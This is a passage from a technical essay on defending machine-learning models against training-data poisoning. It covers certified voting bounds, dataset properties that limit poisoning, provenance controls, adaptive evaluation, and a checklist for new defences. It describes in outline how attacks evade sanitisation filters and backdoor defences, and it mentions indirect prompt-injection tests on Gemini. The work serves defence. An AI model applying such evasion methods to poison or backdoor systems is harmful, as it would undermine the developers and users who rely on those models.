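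That crude attack would very probably succeed, because every model in a denoising ensemble trains on all the images and light noise would leave the copies recognisable. If it succeeds, no proof could extend this kind of certificate to cover gradient matching. A useful certificate would have to limit the change to each image separately, as the interval theorem does, so that it could exclude the 15 airplanes.

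### Some datasets are harder to poison

Worst-case bounds also don't account for differences between datasets. Chornomaz and colleagues proved their lower bound for distributions they constructed to be hard, and real images may be much easier to defend. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four leading attacks on undefended linear classifiers, adding poisons equal to 3% of the clean data. The attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, but the damage varied enormously between datasets.

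Suya and colleagues explain the variation with three properties. A linear classifier gives every input a score, and the sign of the score decides the class. The relevant properties, all measured on the clean model's scores, are:

- the separation between the two classes' average scores;
- the spread of scores within each class;
- the reach, which is the range of scores that a permitted poison could have.

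Data is harder to poison when the separation is large compared with both the spread and the reach. The table shows the results for support vector machines. Adult contains census records, and Enron contains genuine emails and spam.

| Task | Error without poison | Increase from the best attack | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 6s and 9s | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
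| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to how well a classifier resists poisoning. The Adult classifier makes many mistakes on clean data but is hard to make worse, while the spam filter is accurate on clean data but fails badly when poisoned. The explanation works for Adult only if the two ratios leave out inputs that the clean model already misclassifies.

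Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack exactly for a simplified problem with one input value and two bell-shaped classes. For other data they proved an upper limit on the error after poisoning:

$$\text{error}\ \le\ L_{\text{clean}}+\epsilon\,\ell(\text{reach}),$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean model's average loss, $\epsilon$ is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples, and $\ell(\text{reach})$ is the loss on the worst possible poison. For a support vector machine without a regularisation penalty, $\ell(\text{reach})$ is one plus the reach. With a clean loss of 0.05 and 3% poison, a reach of 4 limits the error to 20%. A reach of 40 gives a limit of 128%, which guarantees nothing.

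These properties suggest ways to make data safer. Filtering the Enron data by distance from the class centres raised the ratio of separation to reach from 0.01 to 0.11, but attacks could still raise the error to 28.8%, down from 34.8% without the filter. Better features helped too. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from networks at different stages of training. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the attacks did less damage. The correlation between each ratio and the damage was −0.98.

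This work does not yet extend to targeted attacks. It bounds the average error, and an average of 3% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images allows 300 mistakes. A targeted attacker needs only one and can prepare new poisons for each target. The three properties also describe a whole dataset, so they can't explain why, when Xu and colleagues attacked airplane photographs, some attacks succeeded in every training run and others hardly ever did. Suya and colleagues are optimistic that their findings will generalise, but expect the target's position relative to the rest of the data to matter too.

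A data-dependent theory of targeted poisoning would need to measure how strongly the training set supports a particular prediction. The Lethal Dose Conjecture suggests using the number of clean examples that the best learner needs to get that prediction right. Suya and colleagues point out that this number is usually unknown and hard to determine. They also think the conjecture can greatly overstate the power of attackers who only add examples and aim to lower overall accuracy.

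### Controlling where the data comes from

A developer might reasonably care more about who can alter the training data than about any of these theorems. If checks on the data sources limit an attacker to changing four CIFAR-10 images instead of 500, existing voting certificates protect about half of the predictions.

The theorems also depend on such checks. Each one assumes a limit on what the attacker can change, and a developer can justify that limit only by knowing something about the sources. Gosch and colleagues explicitly assume that someone has verified part of the data and that the attacker controls at most a known fraction of the whole. Trusted features, which could greatly improve voting defences, also require a clean source.

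Source control can't replace theory altogether, because trustworthy sites carry comments from strangers and an attacker can infiltrate a contractor. But knowing the sources can allow a certificate to cover more poisoned images. Suppose 1,000 contributors each supply 50 images, and the developer assigns images to voting groups by contributor instead of by content. A dishonest contributor can then influence only one model, however many of the 50 images are poisoned. A certificate for nine changed groups, which Levine and Feizi's 50 models achieved on half of the CIFAR-10 test images, would cover nine dishonest contributors and 450 poisoned images.

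The models might be less accurate if contributors supply very different pictures. The guarantee would fail if one attacker could open enough accounts to reach more than nine groups, so it would depend on how well the developer verifies identities.

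## What would a new defence have to prove and test?

A new defence would need a theorem that covers attacks of realistic size, because a theorem can be true and still not cover the attack that matters. It would also need experiments in which people who know how the defence works try hard to break it, because a low attack success rate may only mean that nobody has tried the right attack.

### What happened to defences against evasion

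Many defences against evasion attacks, which alter an input at test time, have failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The designers of all nine had argued that their methods would withstand an attacker who knew everything about the model. Seven made the model's gradients useless to an attacker, which hid the model's weaknesses without removing them. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely, cutting accuracy under attack to between 0% and 9%, and the seventh partly, cutting it to 55%. The two remaining defences used adversarial training and kept accuracies of 47% and 15%.

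Researchers responded by doing more adaptive evaluation, which means testing a defence against an attacker who knows it and plans for it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They also broke all thirteen recent defences they tested, although almost all the original papers had included an adaptive evaluation. Most of these defences were no more robust than an undefended model.

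The original evaluations often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than those the designers had tried. But no single strategy worked against all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive evaluation can't be automated. They reported every defence they had picked, not only the ones that broke, but they had picked them to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't tell us what share of all defences would fail.

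*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still finds no defence against evasion that satisfactorily combines large scale, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

### The same pattern in poisoning

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* tested five common filters. The filters stopped every existing attack the researchers tried, so an evaluation that ended there would have found them secure. The researchers then designed attacks to evade the filters. With the filters in place, adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a review classifier's error from 12% to 29%. The filters judged each data point separately, and the poisoned points did not have to look unusual on their own.

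An attacker may not need to know which defence a developer is using. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) tested one general attack, designed to avoid detection and made without this knowledge, on models that predict a number. The attack got past existing defences, some of which left the model worse off than having no defence.

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar problem for malware detectors, where attack success rates still averaged 82–87% under several defences, including voting among five models. This is consistent with the voting theorem, which certifies even a unanimous vote of five against only two insertions or deletions.

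Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences in *SoK*. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, 73% used only the small image sets MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 5% reported the defence's running time. The team then re-tested 15 defences in almost 2,800 successful runs. On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift kept the attack success rate at 1% or less with useful accuracy (66–80%). On CIFAR-100, the same method left an average accuracy of only about 12%. They used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning may give better results.

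Nobody appears to have published a re-evaluation like Tramèr's for the defences against gradient matching. One reason may be that a poisoner has to train a new model for every attempt, whereas an evader can test an attack on a finished model in seconds. At 78 minutes per training run, the time Yang and colleagues reported without a defence, 100 attempts take more than five days on one graphics card, not counting the time to prepare the poisons. The low success rates in earlier sections therefore come mostly from attackers who had not planned for the defence, as did the results for sanitisation filters before 2018.

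### What a theorem has to specify

A guarantee can look strong because its statement leaves something out. Five omissions matter most.

A theorem has to define the changes it covers. Suppose a developer claims protection against perturbations of Euclidean size up to 10, with colour values from 0 to 1. If that limit applies to each image, it easily covers gradient matching, which moves an image by at most about 3.5 at a bound of 16 colour levels. If it applies to the whole dataset, it allows an attacker who alters 500 images equally to move each one by only 0.45, so the theorem doesn't cover the attack. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack on certified defences against evasion. Such an attack can succeed only by making changes that the theorem doesn't cover, unless the proof or its implementation contains a mistake.

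The theorem also has to state what the attacker knows and when. Suppose a guarantee limits an attacker who submits poisons once, before training, to a 5% chance of success. If the developer retrains every week and the attacker can try again each time, the chance of at least one success in a year could be as high as 93%, assuming the weeks are independent. An attacker who studies each new version might do better.

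This concern is realistic. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks and defences (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes three real incidents in which attackers made their poisons after a system's release and relied on it continuing to learn from new data. The targets were Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. Most of the certificates in earlier sections assume that the dataset stays fixed after the attacker has poisoned it, whereas *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) aims to certify models against attackers who adapt as the system learns.

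Another common omission is whether the guarantee applies to each prediction or only to an average. A low average error can still include the one mistake that a targeted attacker wants. A guarantee that attacks succeed against at most 1% of randomly chosen inputs has the same weakness, because attacks could still succeed every time against one input in a hundred, and the attacker may be able to choose which one.

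The theorem must also match how the developer trains. Wang and Feizi state the voting guarantee for a deterministic learner, which always produces the same model from the same data. Training on graphics cards can give slightly different models even with the same random seed. Suppose a vote of 130 to 80 has a certificate for 25 changes. If ten of the winner's models switch to the runner-up by chance when the developer retrains, the lead falls from 50 votes to 30 without any poison. The proof also no longer applies if the developer chooses the learning rate by checking results on the whole suspect dataset, because a single poisoned image can then influence every model in the ensemble.

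Finally, a guarantee that depends on random sampling has a failure probability, and the theorem has to state what that probability refers to. Hong and colleagues write theirs as a probability over poisoned datasets. Taken literally, this would be of little use, because even if 99.9% of the allowed datasets were harmless, the attacker could pick one of the others. The smoothing argument supports a stronger guarantee, that with high probability over the developer's own random noise and training runs, the certificate holds for every dataset within the radius.

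Even then, the probability applies to each certificate separately. At 99.9% confidence, a developer who certifies 10,000 predictions should be prepared for about ten false certificates. To be 99.9% sure that all 10,000 are true, the developer could allow each one a failure probability of one in ten million. With 10,000 models in complete agreement, this reduces the radius from about 3.2 to 2.9 times the noise level $\sigma$. Because the reduction is small, a new defence should include this correction.

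### Is the guarantee useful?

A theorem that specifies all of this may still be useless in practice. The guarantee should hold at the poison budgets that real attacks use, and the defence's accuracy and the computation it requires should be acceptable to someone who is free not to use it. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 89% more than doubles the number of mistakes.

Designers could publish a short record that lists these facts together. The example below describes an imaginary defence, and all its results are invented. Its developer learns image features from a trusted collection, divides the CIFAR-10 training images into 1,000 groups, trains a simple classifier on each group and combines their predictions by vote.

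| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Changes covered | Any insertions or deletions of training images; altering an image counts as two changes |
| Attacker's knowledge | Everything, including random seeds, but the attacker acts before training and cannot touch the trusted collection |
| Scope | Each prediction separately |
| Training covered | Deterministic, with settings chosen without the suspect data |
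| Failure probability | None |
| Certified accuracy | 50% against 195 altered images; 0% against 500 |
| Clean accuracy | 89%, compared with 95% undefended |
| Cost | Training takes 2 hours instead of 1.3; predictions take 5% longer |
| Strongest adaptive attack, 500 altered images | Easy targets: 9 successes in 100 (95% interval 4–16%); hard targets: 1 in 100 (0–5%) |
| JPEG compression, same test | Easy targets: 12 successes in 100 (6–20%); clean accuracy 90% |

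This defence fails the main test, because it certifies nothing against the 500 altered images of a typical attack. Tuning could not change that, since a defence with 1,000 models can never certify against more than 250 altered images. But a developer could reasonably use it if their checks on data sources would stop anyone from altering more than 195 images.

In the last two rows, JPEG compression did about as well as the defence in the attack test, and it needs only one model. The only reason to prefer the defence is therefore its certificate. A paper that reported only the fall in attack success would have given a very different impression of the defence.

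### Experiments to run alongside the proof

Developers need experiments because a certificate usually covers less than they want to defend against. In the imaginary record, the proof does not cover attacks on 251 to 500 images, so only testing can give any information about them.

The most important experiment is an adaptive evaluation, and it should include evidence that the attack was a serious attempt. Athalye and colleagues recommend a check for evasion attacks that also applies to poisoning. The attack should succeed more often as the evaluator allows larger changes, and nearly always when there is no limit. If it keeps failing, the attack is probably faulty. A poisoning evaluator can raise the budget and the perturbation bound in the same way, and report the point at which the defence fails.

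An adaptive attack can do worse than a standard one. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested eight defences for Google's Gemini models against three attacks that hide instructions in text the model reads. The adaptive version did worse than the standard one in eight of the 24 combinations of attack and defence. An evaluator should therefore run both versions and report the more successful one.

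*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), on models that summarise text, is a good example of informative reporting. Its filter found 90.4% of the poisoned examples in the standard test, but only 73.8% when the attacker had planned for it. A separate check on the trained models still flagged all the poisoned ones, but their average score was only 8.1, against a threshold of 7.5. The defence's designers devised these attacks themselves, as in most of the evaluations that Tramèr and colleagues overturned, so a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

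The tests should cover several families of attack, because a defence that stops one may not stop the others. Ordinary adversarial training, for example, stopped nearly all the gradient-matching attacks in Hong and colleagues' comparison but hardly any of the bullseye polytope ones. A defence against clean-label poisoning in general would have to be tested against gradient matching, a feature-space attack and a clean-label backdoor, with both per-pixel and Euclidean limits on the perturbations. The tests would also have to cover both fine-tuning and training from scratch, unless the defence's designers claim that it works for only one.

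Tests of a defence should report results for easy and hard targets in separate rows. If a fifth of targets are easy and the attack still succeeds on 40% of them, but on only 1% of the rest, the average success rate is 8.8%, and a serious weakness is easy to miss in that average. Xu and colleagues argue that researchers who propose attacks should report results on the hardest targets. For a defence, the easy targets matter most because they are the worst case. Evaluators should sort targets by difficulty before the test, using only models trained on clean data, and leave out images that those models already give the attacker's label.

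Every success rate also needs an error bar. If an attack succeeds in 5 of 100 independent trials, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 2% to 11%. If it never succeeds in 100 trials, the interval still extends to almost 4%. Comparing defences takes more trials. An evaluator needs about 200 for each defence to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 2% and an 8% success rate.

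Repeated trainings on the same target are not independent trials. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, more than half of the attacks succeeded in all eight trainings. If attacks on a given target either always succeeded or always failed, 80 runs on ten targets would provide no more information than ten runs, one on each. Extra runs are therefore usually more useful on new targets. Some repeats are still necessary because training results vary. When Abad and colleagues ran the same test ten times, accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of them.

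A new defence should also beat simple alternatives, including JPEG compression, random noise, stronger data augmentation and, for a filter, removing the same number of images at random. It must be compared with an undefended model trained with the same recipe, since changing the recipe alone can weaken gradient matching. Abad and colleagues add that designers should tune every method equally or leave them all at their default settings, and should report how the defence affects a model when there is no poison.

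### What NIST says about poisoning defences

Vassilev and colleagues recommend much the same testing. They want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, and to consider attacks that nobody has used yet. They acknowledge that this is difficult and slow, which is why many published evaluations are weak. They also call for standardised benchmarks, because the lack of reliable ones makes results from different papers "routinely incomparable".

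A defence that improves robustness may also worsen accuracy or some other property. One recommendation is therefore to measure these properties together for any new defence and plot the trade-offs. If one defence is more robust and another more accurate, neither is better overall, but a defence that is worse than another on both measures can be ruled out.

In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite an impossibility result for attacks that cause errors across a whole subgroup of inputs. Sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data than when the attack is stealthy. Most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers, and two common filters failed against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors. Vassilev and colleagues find the results of certified training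 encouraging, but say it needs more work before it can handle more complex models and several types of data.

One proposed defence against targeted poisoning combines sanitisation with provenance checks and ordinary security measures, such as controlling who can edit the training data. Another is poison forensics, in which investigators trace a suspicious error back to the training examples responsible. Forensics starts after an attack has succeeded, so it cannot prevent the first mistake, but it gives developers a way to respond when other defences have failed.
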